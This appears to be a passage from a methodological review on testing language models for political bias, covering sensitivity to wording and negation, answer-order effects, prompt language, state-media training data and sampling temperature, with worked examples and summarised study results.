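The standard deviation across wordings measures how far the overall score typically moves:

standard deviation = √[sum of (score under each wording - average score)² ÷ (number of wordings - 1)]

Suppose a model responds to five statements under four wordings. In this invented table, -1 is a left-wing answer, +1 is a right-wing answer, and each row's score is the average of its answers.

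| Wording | Tax | Welfare | Unions | Trade | Housing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is your opinion?" | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -0.6 |
| "What is your view?" | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -0.2 |
| "State your opinion." | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1.0 |
| "How do you perceive this?" | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -0.2 |

With the top row as the baseline, each of the other three wordings changes one answer out of five, so 3 of 15 comparisons are flips, a rate of 20%. A tester could instead count the statements on which any wording changes the answer, which are welfare, unions and trade, or 3 out of 5 (60%). Both figures are correct. The second can rise but not fall as the tester adds wordings, so flip rates from different studies are not comparable unless the studies count in the same way.

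The average score is -0.5. The four scores differ from it by -0.1, +0.3, -0.5 and +0.3, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.44. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.38.

The score can stay the same even when answers flip. If "What is your view?" had also turned the trade answer left-wing, that row would contain two flips, but its score would be -0.6, the same as the baseline, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A model with a steady overall score can therefore still give unreliable answers about particular policies.

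In ten draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest values are on average about three standard deviations apart. The 2.5-point gap that Röttger and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 on the social axis would therefore fit a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points. That is still large for a model whose average was only a few points from the centre.

### Negation and the habit of agreeing

In the most thorough early test of reliability, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 statements about concrete policies from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. For each statement, they added three paraphrases, a negation using "not", and a version that reversed the meaning without "not". They combined the statements with six instructions, some personal ("Do you agree or disagree?") and some framed as a classification task, and listed the two answer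 labels in both orders.

They sampled 30 answers per prompt and counted an answer as clear only if the model's lean was statistically distinguishable from a near-even split. To pass every test, a model had to give the same clear answer to the paraphrased and label-swapped versions, and the reverse answer to the negated and opposite versions.

To compare the models with people, the researchers also had six students answer 50 of the statements in their original, paraphrased, negated and opposite forms. The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how closely answers to the reworded statements match answers to the originals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when the answers tend to be opposites. A good score is therefore close to 1 for paraphrases and strongly negative for negations and opposites. The last column shows how often a model gave the same answer under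 all six instructions.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same answer under all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | -0.10 | -0.12 | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.17 | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | -0.30 | -0.25 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | -0.36 | -0.34 | 74.8% |
| Students | 0.90 | -0.69 | -0.65 | |

The largest Llama 2 model handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but every model did much worse than the students on negation, a weakness that testing only paraphrases would miss. Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama 2 model did no better on negation than random answers would have.

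A model's tendency to agree with statements can look like a political position. Ceron and colleagues simulated a model that agrees with every statement and found that it matched left-wing and centre parties better than right-wing ones, because right-wing parties had disagreed with more of the statements. They therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, using only statements on which a model had passed all the tests. The models were closer to left-wing parties in both groups, so a tendency to agree can't explain the whole lean. Ceron and colleagues considered the lean reliable only for the two largest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

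They also found that the answers did not form a consistent left-wing programme. The medium and large models supported expanding the welfare state and a liberal society, but most also supported law-and-order policies, and they generally took no clear side on restricting migration.

Not every model tends to agree with statements. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several models in English, German and Polish and found a bias toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In Ceron and colleagues' data, by contrast, all the models except the smallest Llama 2 tended to agree. Since the direction varies, testers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount of agreement. They need statements worded in both directions, like the paired left and right versions that Faulborn and colleagues used. Even the earliest Political Compass study of ChatGPT,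 by Hartmann and colleagues, showed signs of the problem. Röttger and colleagues point out that the model looked much more centrist on the negated version of the test than on the original.

### Why testers reverse the options

Models also have biases that come from the answer list rather than the statement. A model may tend to choose the first option, or the option labelled A. Debevc and colleagues presented the same options in four arrangements to separate these biases from answers based on the statement.

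| Arrangement | Options in the order shown | "Always pick the first" gives | "Always pick A" gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A strongly disagree, B disagree, C agree, D strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Wording reversed | A strongly agree, B agree, C disagree, D strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | D strongly disagree, C disagree, B agree, A strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
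| Both reversed | D strongly agree, C agree, B disagree, A strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first option gets the false authoritarian score of about (0, +4.36) if only the original arrangement is used. Over all four arrangements, it answers "strongly disagree" twice and "strongly agree" twice. These answers have equal and opposite effects on the score, so the average is zero, as it is for a model that always picks A. Reversing only the wording would also cancel the effects of both habits, but the extra arrangements let a tester distinguish a preference for a position in the list from a preference for a letter.

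Averaging across the four arrangements of the answer options does not correct for acquiescence. A model that picks "agree" wherever it appears will give the same answer in all four, and the Political Compass Test's social statements are too unbalanced to cancel this out. A careful test therefore needs to reverse the statements as well as reorder the options, because reordering corrects only for a tendency to favour certain positions in the list.

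### Three hundred prompts for each model

Changing one thing at a time shows its effect around one baseline prompt, but the effect may be different around another. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Debevc and colleagues' options for language, preamble, instruction and so on allow 134,400 different prompts, and each would have to be tested with all 62 statements. They used a sample instead, in the following steps.

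1. They chose eight open models: four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and four Qwen 3 models (4 to 32 billion).
2. They listed the features to vary: 14 languages, no preamble or one of five, five instructions, question before options or the reverse, four kinds of answer label, and the four arrangements above. Some runs also used a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as someone with a given ideology, in ten wordings.
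3. They drew 300 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads the sample evenly over the options for each feature. Each arrangement appears about 75 times, for example, and each instruction about 60 times.
4. They ran all 62 statements under each combination, which makes 18,600 questions, and read the models' answer probabilities directly. They repeated this for each persona, for the model without a persona, and at three levels of compression (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory).
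5. They averaged the 300 scores to estimate the model's position, and used a statistical model to estimate how much of the spread came from each feature.

The result is the model's position and how much it varies across a stated range of prompts. The design estimates the average effect of each feature well, but 300 prompts are too few to show how every pair of features interacts. The average also depends on which wordings the researchers included, and five instructions written by one team are not a random sample of the ways people ask questions.

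### Which changes moved the score

Prompt language was one of the largest influences, often moving scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Putting the options before the question consistently had a smaller effect than language. Compression mattered least in the larger models. Instructions, answer labels, option arrangement and persona wording had effects in between, and their ranking varied between models and axes.

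In the seven models above 1 billion parameters, preamble, instruction, arrangement and persona wording all had statistically significant effects on both axes. With 5,400 runs per model, even a trivial effect will be significant, so statistical significance alone doesn't show that the effects are large. The smallest Gemma model was less sensitive to several of these features, but only because its answers contained almost no political signal to change.

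Preambles had the most striking effects. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test usually moved it slightly toward the centre. Another preamble told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In Debevc and colleagues' English chat version, where the models wrote a reply before choosing an option, this preamble moved the social score toward the authoritarian end by 0.59 to 3.12 points in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

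Judging by the individual answers, the likeliest explanation is that this preamble made the models agree with whatever the statement said. On a four-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", it raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps. It also raised agreement that astrology accurately explains many things by 1.20 steps, although belief in astrology is not an authoritarian position. These comparisons of single statements were exploratory, but they suggest a risk in using strong language to overcome refusals, because the language may produce the agreement that the tester then records as a stance.

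### Stability in parliamentary votes

Other evidence suggests that a model's overall lean can persist when the wording changes. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against more than 15,000 real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then compared the models' votes with those of the parties. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and centre-left parties and least with right-wing conservative ones.

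For the Dutch and Norwegian motions, the researchers repeated the test with five variants of the prompt. One added detail to the instruction, three replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs of labels (such as "support" and "oppose"), and one reversed the order of the labels. A motion counted as flipped if any variant changed the model's vote. Small models such as Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Llama 2 7B flipped on a noticeable share of motions, while the two larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, rarely did. The models' positions relative to the parties hardly changed under any wording.

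This seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on more than a third of statements. Differences between the studies could explain this. Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings, which gave each answer more chances to flip, and they put emotional pressure on the model. A motion is also a request for the government to do something specific, whereas many Political Compass statements are slogans, on which a model's probabilities may be more evenly split. Chen and colleagues found that both GPT models put nearly all their probability on one of the two votes. Both studies used a temperature of zero, at which a change in wording flips an answer only if it moves the probability past 50%. A small change is unlikely to do that when the probability starts near 100%.

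The number of questions also matters. The economic score on the Political Compass is based on so few statements that a few changed answers can move it a long way. With the thousands of motions in the parliamentary study, scattered changes in both directions largely cancel out. The study is therefore good evidence that the general direction of a model's votes doesn't depend on the instruction, but it doesn't show that the model's view of a particular motion is reliable. It also kept the text of the motions the same, so it didn't test whether rewording or negating them would change the votes.

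A model can also have a low flip rate because it tends to give the same vote whatever the question. Chen and colleagues found that models with a strong tendency toward one vote flipped less often on that vote. A model that always voted "for" would never flip. Stability therefore counts in a model's favour only if its answers also change when the content of the question does.

### Steadying the answers with examples

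Testers can also try to make the model less sensitive to wording. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) did this by putting answered questions into the prompt. They used a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire that 192 elected members of the national parliament had filled in.

The prompt presents one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions as if they were earlier turns in a chat. It then adds a new question, such as whether innocent people have anything to fear from state security measures. The researchers record the probability that the model answers yes, repeat the process with the other politicians' answers, and take the average. The bias score is

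bias = average predicted probability of "yes" - share of politicians who answered "yes"

If a model predicts "yes" with an average probability of 58% and half the politicians actually said yes, its bias is +8 percentage points.

To test the method, Haller and colleagues wrote 50 paraphrases of each of seven target questions. The table shows the standard deviation of the bias score across paraphrases, in percentage points, for the assistant versions of the models. The middle column shows a control in which they replaced the politicians' answers with random ones.

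| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |

Examples in the prompt made every model steadier, although GPT-3.5 gained little. For the smaller models, examples with random answers worked about as well as examples with real ones. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing the model the answer format, which concentrates its probability on "yes" and "no". Only the two largest Llama models gained much more from the real answers. The method also works on base models, which almost never reply "yes" or "no" to a question without examples, so testers can use it to compare a model before and after post-training.

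The method requires a survey with individual responses from a suitable population, and each bias score takes one long prompt per respondent. The order of the examples also matters because the last one strongly influences the model's answer.

More seriously, the method changes what the tester is measuring. A score of zero means that the model's predictions match the average of these Swiss politicians once it has seen their other answers. A model that is good at inferring one answer from 60 others will score near zero, whatever it would say to a user who asks the question without providing those answers. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score may still be biased without the examples. The method is therefore better suited to studying how post-training changes a model's predictions than to measuring a chatbot's default stance.

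Stability alone is not an adequate goal. The base version of OLMo had the lowest variation of any model in the study, at 1.9 points, but it answered "no" to every question.

### Are newer models steadier?

Larger models seem to answer more consistently. They did so in Ceron and colleagues' tests and in the parliamentary votes, and a 2026 extension of Ceron and colleagues' dataset gave similar results. That extension, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026), rewrote the statements by grammatical rule, for example by making them passive or moving the emphasis, and also used the negated and opposite versions. Depending on the type of rewrite, Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model flipped on 3.5% to 27.0% of comparisons, and the 12-billion version on 0% to 19.0%. Qwen 3 showed a similar difference between its 4-billion and 14-billion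 versions.

Part of that improvement may come from how Huang and colleagues count flips. They include a comparison only if the model clearly leans one way on both versions of the statement. The smaller Gemma model had a clear lean almost every time and the larger one only slightly more than half the time, so many of the larger model's uncertain answers were excluded. But a separate measure that includes those answers also improved. Rewrites that preserved the meaning typically moved the smaller model's answer by 0.63 to 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, and the larger one's by 0.53 to 0.92.

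There is weaker evidence that being newer makes a model more consistent. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 contentious issues, with three wordings of each question. GPT-5 contradicted itself on one issue and the older Mistral 7B on 11, but GPT-4o, which is also older than GPT-5, contradicted itself on only one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than GPT-4o, did so on seven.

These counts depend heavily on the choice of issues. All nine models answered consistently across the three wordings when asked whether women should have equal rights, but eight contradicted themselves on whether India or Pakistan is in the right over Kashmir. A test with more questions like the one on equal rights would make the models look more stable. The researchers also took only one answer per wording, at a high temperature, so some of the contradictions may be due to chance rather than the wording.

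Some recent models are still sensitive to format. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026), models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families played Chilean, French and Brazilian citizens and chose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the positions of the two proposals changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices. The models were predicting other people's choices, so this is weak evidence about their own stance, but a tendency to choose by position would distort a direct test in the same way.

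The original prompt gave each simulated citizen's politics only as a number on a scale. In a follow-up with one Qwen 3 model, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", which changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of choices. In Chile, the correlation between the simulated citizens' left-right divide on each proposal and that of real people went from moderately negative (about -0.46) to moderately positive (about 0.40). Without the labels, the model may have confused the two ends of the scale, which averaging over option orders would not have revealed.

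Reasoning before answering may make a model less sensitive to wording. Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen 3's scores varied less across prompts in "thinking" mode than in ordinary chat, with the typical spread 44% smaller on the social axis and 15% smaller on the economic one. But other settings also differed between the modes, so reasoning may not explain the whole reduction.

Larger models' answers probably change less under simple rewording, but the apparent improvement from one generation to the next could easily come from easier questions, fewer wordings or a more lenient way of counting flipped answers. To find out, someone would need to run one fixed set of statements, paraphrases, reversals and option orders on successive versions of the same model. Until then, anyone who claims that a new model is stable needs evidence from that model.

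## Testing whether the language of the prompt changes the result

People use chatbots in dozens of languages, but many political tests use only English. To find out whether a result holds for French or Arabic speakers, a tester has to translate the questions, which can change their meaning because political terms often have no exact equivalent. "Liberal" usually suggests the left in American English, for example, while the French "libéral" usually refers to support for free markets. The model has also learned each language from different text. A position that is ordinary in one country can be radical in another. "The rich are too highly taxed" brings different tax rates to mind in Sweden and Mexico, so a model that disagrees in both Swedish and Spanish may not be taking the same position.

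If a score changes with the language of the prompt, the cause could be the translation, the text the model learned from, or a real difference in what counts as neutral. Most studies can't fully separate these causes.

### Letting each model define its own scale

*Clash of Languages* had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, including Chinese, Greek and Swahili. The models produced about 74,000 passages, such as news articles and editorials. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers measured the model's neutral writing against its own arguments for and against a position, so they didn't have to decide what counts as centrist in each country.

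1. The model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. On climate change, for example, it wrote in support of environmental policies, against them and simply about them.
2. Software turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
3. A simple statistical classifier learned to distinguish the "for" embeddings from the "against" ones.
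4. The classifier estimated the probability p that each neutral passage was a "for" passage. The passage's score is 2p - 1, which runs from -1 (against) to +1 (for), so a probability of 65% gives a score of +0.3.
5. The researchers repeated this with three embedding programs, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The average for the ten neutral passages is the model's neutral point on that topic in that language.

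This method avoids imposing one country's political scale on another, but it can miss some shifts between languages. If a model's arguments for and against a policy both move to the left in one language, its neutral point may stay in the same position relative to them.

Three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the classifier's scores. For individual passages, their ratings correlated with the scores at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters correlated with each other at 0.64. When ratings and scores were averaged by topic, their correlation rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. The neutral point is therefore much more useful for averages than for single passages.

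### Language against model

The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variance in the neutral point as the choice of model did.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences among passages with the same model, language and topic | 88.0% |
| Effect of language that is the same on every topic | 1.0% |
| Effect of language that depends on the topic | 6.4% |
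| Topic | 3.1% |
| Anything specific to a model | 1.4% |

The bottom four rows make up the systematic part, about 12% of the total. Language accounts for 62% of that part, topic for 26% and model for 12%. Most of the other 88% reflects wording, because each passage answered a differently worded request, and the share barely changed at temperature zero. Comparing one French answer with one English answer would therefore reveal very little about the effect of language.

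The effect of language depends heavily on the topic. Averaged across models, neutral passages about healthcare were further toward the "against" side in English than in any other language, but English passages about democracy were on the "for" side. On public transport, all 11 models were more favourable in Chinese than in Portuguese, but on some other topics the order reversed. A tester therefore can't correct for language by subtracting a fixed amount from every French score. A comparison of 11 of the topics with the World Values Survey showed no significant correlation with national values, although 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

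The models' patterns were similar. The average results of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61. The models may have picked up similar associations from the text in each language. But they all received the same translated phrases, so a quirk in the translation could also produce this agreement.

The researchers estimated how much word choice matters by comparing neutral requests that used interchangeable phrases, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the phrase moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation could easily explain part of the language effect, but it would have to matter much more than a choice of synonym to explain all of it.

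The researchers also found a bias that appeared in every language. A model judge compared passages written for and against the same position and graded 14.5% of the pairs as unequal. Unequal pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where the "for" side supported gender policies, migration and environmental policies. Unequal pairs favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. Models also hedged more when arguing against a position, particularly in English and German. The overall rate is uncertain because another judge graded under 3% of pairs as unequal, but the judges agreed on which topics had the most unequal pairs and which side was favoured more often.

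### The same questionnaire in English, Spanish and French

Multiple-choice results also change with the language of the prompt. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested five models on the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test. Each model took each version four times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the average economic and social scores.

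| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | (-5.7, -3.9) | (-3.5, -3.2) | (-0.9, +0.3) |
| GPT-4o | (-5.7, -5.3) | (-5.7, -6.7) | (-6.6, -7.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | (-5.7, -6.1) | (-5.8, -6.7) | (-7.4, -6.9) |
| Qwen-2.5 | (-6.3, -6.0) | (-6.3, -6.4) | (-6.0, -6.7) |
| Mistral Large | (-4.9, -5.3) | (-6.6, -6.6) | (-6.2, -7.4) |

Every model was on the economic left in all three languages, and all were on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French. Exact positions varied with the language, but not in a common direction. French made GPT-3.5 look far more right-wing and GPT-5.2 more left-wing.

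The repeated runs show how much these shifts vary by chance. The researchers calculated the difference between languages in each of the four runs, then took the standard deviation of the four differences. GPT-4o scored 1.46 points more libertarian in Spanish than in English, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the shift. GPT-5.2's economic score differed by only 0.09 points between the same two languages, with a standard deviation of 0.74, which is not a detectable change.

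These shifts changed how the models ranked against each other. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five swapped order between English and Spanish or between English and French, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about five pairs, so the English ranking was almost useless for predicting the Spanish or French one. Some swaps mean little because the models were nearly tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

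The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations. In Spanish, this changed the wording of 55 of the 62 statements. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of statements, 12 kept their direction and still did not depend on a handful. This is good evidence that the official translations did not cause the overall pattern.

Rewording the statements in all three languages had a larger effect. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this difference disappeared after the rewording. Qwen-2.5 initially showed no economic difference between the two languages, but scored 1.5 points further left in Spanish with the new wording. Some of this is probably because rewording shifted the English scores to the right, so a slant in the English questions can look like an effect of Spanish.

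### When a small shift matters

The average difference between English and Spanish was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. In Debevc and colleagues' 14-language experiment, language often moved scores by a similar amount, 0.5 to 0.8 points. But they found that language rarely changed the order of the positions they compared, which seems to contradict the result for model rankings.

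Debevc and colleagues compared personas, while the three-language study compared the default positions of different models. In every language, a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the authoritarian right. Personas are usually far enough apart that a shift of less than a point won't reorder them, but default positions can be much closer together. In English, the five models in the three-language study were only 0.58 points apart on average on the economic axis. The persona result suggests that the larger models understand political labels in many languages, but it doesn't justify ranking models on a test in one language.

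Shifts on different topics can also cancel out in a compass score, whereas *Clash of Languages* scores each topic separately. It uses free text, which can differ in emphasis between languages even when a model would choose "disagree" in both. The two kinds of score use different scales, so a gap of 0.5 on one is not equivalent to the same gap on the other.

Some studies find almost no effect of language. According to the literature review in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó found very few significant differences between five Western European languages on 239 voting-advice statements. They kept only the six of 15 models that passed their consistency checks. This suggests that reliable models can give similar answers in closely related languages, but it is weak evidence about Arabic or Thai.

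Stability across languages can also be misleading. The same review describes a test in 33 languages by Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, in which smaller models were the most stable. These models may have been guessing, which puts a model near the centre in every language.

### State-controlled media as a possible cause

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested one explanation for these differences. A government that controls the media also controls some of the text that models learn the local language from, so models may describe that government more favourably in that language.

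The study compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries where one language is dominant. In countries with less media freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little. This is a correlation, and countries with less media freedom also differ in other ways, such as how much text their people publish online and perhaps how much they support the government.

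Waight and colleagues therefore examined each step of the proposed mechanism in China. They first looked for state-coordinated news in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) closely matched such news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. Commercial models had also memorised some of this material. When given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text.

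The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, extra pretraining on state-coordinated media. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

Finally, the researchers checked whether commercial models behaved as this mechanism would predict. In a blinded comparison, nine people rated the Chinese answer about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Tests with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea showed the same pattern.

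The pretraining experiment is the best evidence of cause, because it changed the training text and measured the result. It shows that state media in the training text can make a model more favourable to a government, but not how much of the gap between languages in commercial chatbots comes from state media. The developers of those chatbots don't publish their training data, and post-training could also differ between languages.

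These results are compatible with *Clash of Languages*, which found no consistent lean by language. A country's controlled media may praise its government every day without taking much of a position on public transport or renewable energy.

### Choosing languages and checking translations

Testers should start with the languages that the model's users speak, and include English for comparison with earlier work. They should also ask questions about a particular government in that country's main language. Debevc and colleagues found that prompting in French or German could move scores about as much as prompting in Slovenian, Bulgarian or Persian, so testing only languages with little online text, on the assumption that they will differ most, could miss large effects.

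Each question needs at least two independent translations, preferably checked by native speakers. If a shift appears with only one of them, the translation is more likely the cause. Translating the text back into English with another system is an easy way to find errors, but a difference in wording isn't necessarily an error. In *Clash of Languages*, one system returned the original phrase only 46% of the time, partly because it often chose a synonym.

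Translation errors that reverse the meaning matter most, because they could turn a request for one side into a request for the other. A model judge flagged possible errors of this kind in 29 of the 225 translated phrases that set the stance of a request, such as "in favor of" or "opposing". People had not finished checking these, so it isn't clear how many were real errors.

If some translations remain doubtful, testers can recalculate the score without them. In the three-language study, ten Spanish statements differed noticeably in meaning from their English versions. Dropping them did not change the direction of the clearest shifts between Spanish and English.

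Testers also need several wordings and repeated runs in each language. *Clash of Languages* used ten passages per combination, and its averages across models had an estimated reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. For one model on one topic in one language, the figure was only about 0.40. A claim that a particular chatbot is biased about immigration in Turkish would need many more than ten passages to support it.

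Reports should give a separate score for each language by default. A combined score is reasonable only if the differences between languages are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, both overall and on each topic. Otherwise the average may not describe the model's answers in any language. For example, if a model disagrees that the rich are too highly taxed in 90% of English runs and 50% of French ones, a combined figure of 70% is wrong for both languages.

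## Setting the temperature and the number of runs

After settling the wording and language of a question, a tester must choose a temperature and decide how many times to ask it. There is no standard choice. Several of the studies described so far used a temperature of zero, the three-language study used 0.5, and *Clash of Languages* used 0.7. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 to place models on the political compass and zero to test methods of steering them.

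### What temperature does to an answer

For each possible next token, a model computes a number called a logit. The software then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(k) = exp(z(k) ÷ T) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j) ÷ T)

Here z(k) is the logit of token k and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between tokens, and higher ones shrink them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

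With only two options, the result depends on the difference between their logits. This difference is the log-odds, d, and the formula becomes

p(agree) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(-d ÷ T))

Suppose a model's log-odds for "agree" are +0.2 on some statement. It agrees 55% of the time at T = 1 and every time at T = 0. If a harmless rewording lowers the log-odds to -0.1, agreement falls from 55% to 47.5% at T = 1, but from 100% to 0% at T = 0. The rewording has the same small effect on the model in both cases, but at T = 0 it looks like a complete change of position.

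Temperature also affects how strong a lean appears when the wording stays the same. In the earlier worked example about taxing the rich, the model's answer moved its score 0.15 points to the left at T = 1. The same logits would move it 0.08 points at T = 2, 0.23 points at T = 0.5, and 0.25 points at T = 0. Two testers could therefore publish different scores for the same model and questionnaire just because they chose different temperatures.

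### Two sources of variation

If a tester runs a questionnaire many times with several wordings, the scores vary for two reasons. The software can draw different answers to the same prompt, and changing the wording changes the probability the model gives each answer. Debevc and colleagues separate these two sources of variance with a standard result, the law of total variance.

Let C be the score from one run, M(s) the average score over many runs with wording s, and μ the average over all wordings. The distance of any score from the overall average has two parts:

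C - μ = (C - M(s)) + (M(s) - μ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2 × (C - M(s)) × (M(s) - μ). Within one wording, the second bracket is constant and the first averages zero, so the cross term disappears on average. This leaves

total variance = average over wordings of the variance between runs + variance between the wordings' averages

Debevc and colleagues call the first term response entropy, the spread that remains when the prompt is fixed. The second is prompt sensitivity, which in their experiment covers every feature of the prompt they varied, including language.

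The table applies this to the two wordings above, counting "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0.

| Temperature | Agreement, first wording | Agreement, second wording | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 55.0% | 47.5% | 0.2484 | 0.0014 | 0.2498 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 45.0% | 0.2439 | 0.0055 | 0.2494 |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 0.1508 | 0.0936 | 0.2444 |
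| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The total variation is almost the same at both temperatures. At T = 1 nearly all of it is random variation between runs, and at T = 0 all of it comes from the wording. A tester who used only the first wording at T = 0 would get the same answer a hundred times and might conclude that the model has a firm position.

The total variation doesn't always stay constant. If the model had leaned slightly toward "agree" on both wordings, it would have agreed every time at T = 0, and all the variation would have disappeared. The result would be stable, but a 55% inclination to agree would look like unanimity.

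### A sweep from 0 to 2

Debevc and colleagues recalculated their results at temperatures from 0 to 2 for the four largest of their eight Gemma and Qwen models. They left out the smaller ones, which score near the centre at any temperature. They rescaled the probabilities of the four answer options for each temperature rather than generating new text, so the results apply to multiple-choice answers and may not hold for essays.

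Total variation stayed roughly constant as the temperature changed. Most of it was response entropy at high temperatures, while prompt sensitivity made up a larger share at low temperatures, much as in the table.

The choice of temperature matters more for Qwen than for Gemma. Gemma's results were nearly the same at every temperature, which suggests that these models already put most of their probability on one option. For example, a model with log-odds of 6 agrees 99.8% of the time at T = 1 and still 95% at T = 2. The Qwen models spread their probability more widely, so lowering the temperature turned much more of their random variation into prompt sensitivity. Comparing the two families at T = 0 could therefore make Qwen look unusually sensitive to wording.

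### Is 1 the right temperature?

Debevc and colleagues conclude from this sweep that T = 1 is the best setting for estimating a model's position, but two of their three reasons are weak.

They say that T = 1 maximises the political signal, which they measure as the distance between the average scores of the model's personas. But their results show the signal falling steadily as the temperature rises, so it is strongest at T = 0. They also say that T = 1 gives the expected balance of variation between the economic and social axes. At T = 0, the Qwen models' social scores are more sensitive to the prompt than their economic scores, which reverses the pattern at T = 1. This counts against T = 0 only if the pattern at T = 1 is correct, which is the point in dispute.

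Their other reason is that T = 1 avoids inflating prompt sensitivity. This is a good argument against T = 0, but not for T = 1 in particular, because T = 2 would reduce prompt sensitivity further.

A simpler argument for T = 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Any other value strengthens or weakens the lean by an amount the tester has chosen.

Other temperatures suit other questions. A study of what users of a particular chatbot see should use that chatbot's own settings. Temperature doesn't matter when the aim is only to find the most likely answer, because it never changes the order of the options. Debevc and colleagues used the most likely answers for this reason when they checked whether a model's individual answers pointed the same way.

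### When temperature made little difference

In several experiments, changing the temperature barely affected the average result. *Clash of Languages* regenerated every neutral passage at T = 0 for five of its 11 models, keeping the prompts and scoring the same. The average scores for each combination of language and topic correlated at 0.967 with those at T = 0.7. For individual combinations of model, language and topic, the correlation was 0.878. Language accounted for 70.4% of the systematic variation at T = 0 and 70.9% at T = 0.7. This is good evidence that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the temperature.

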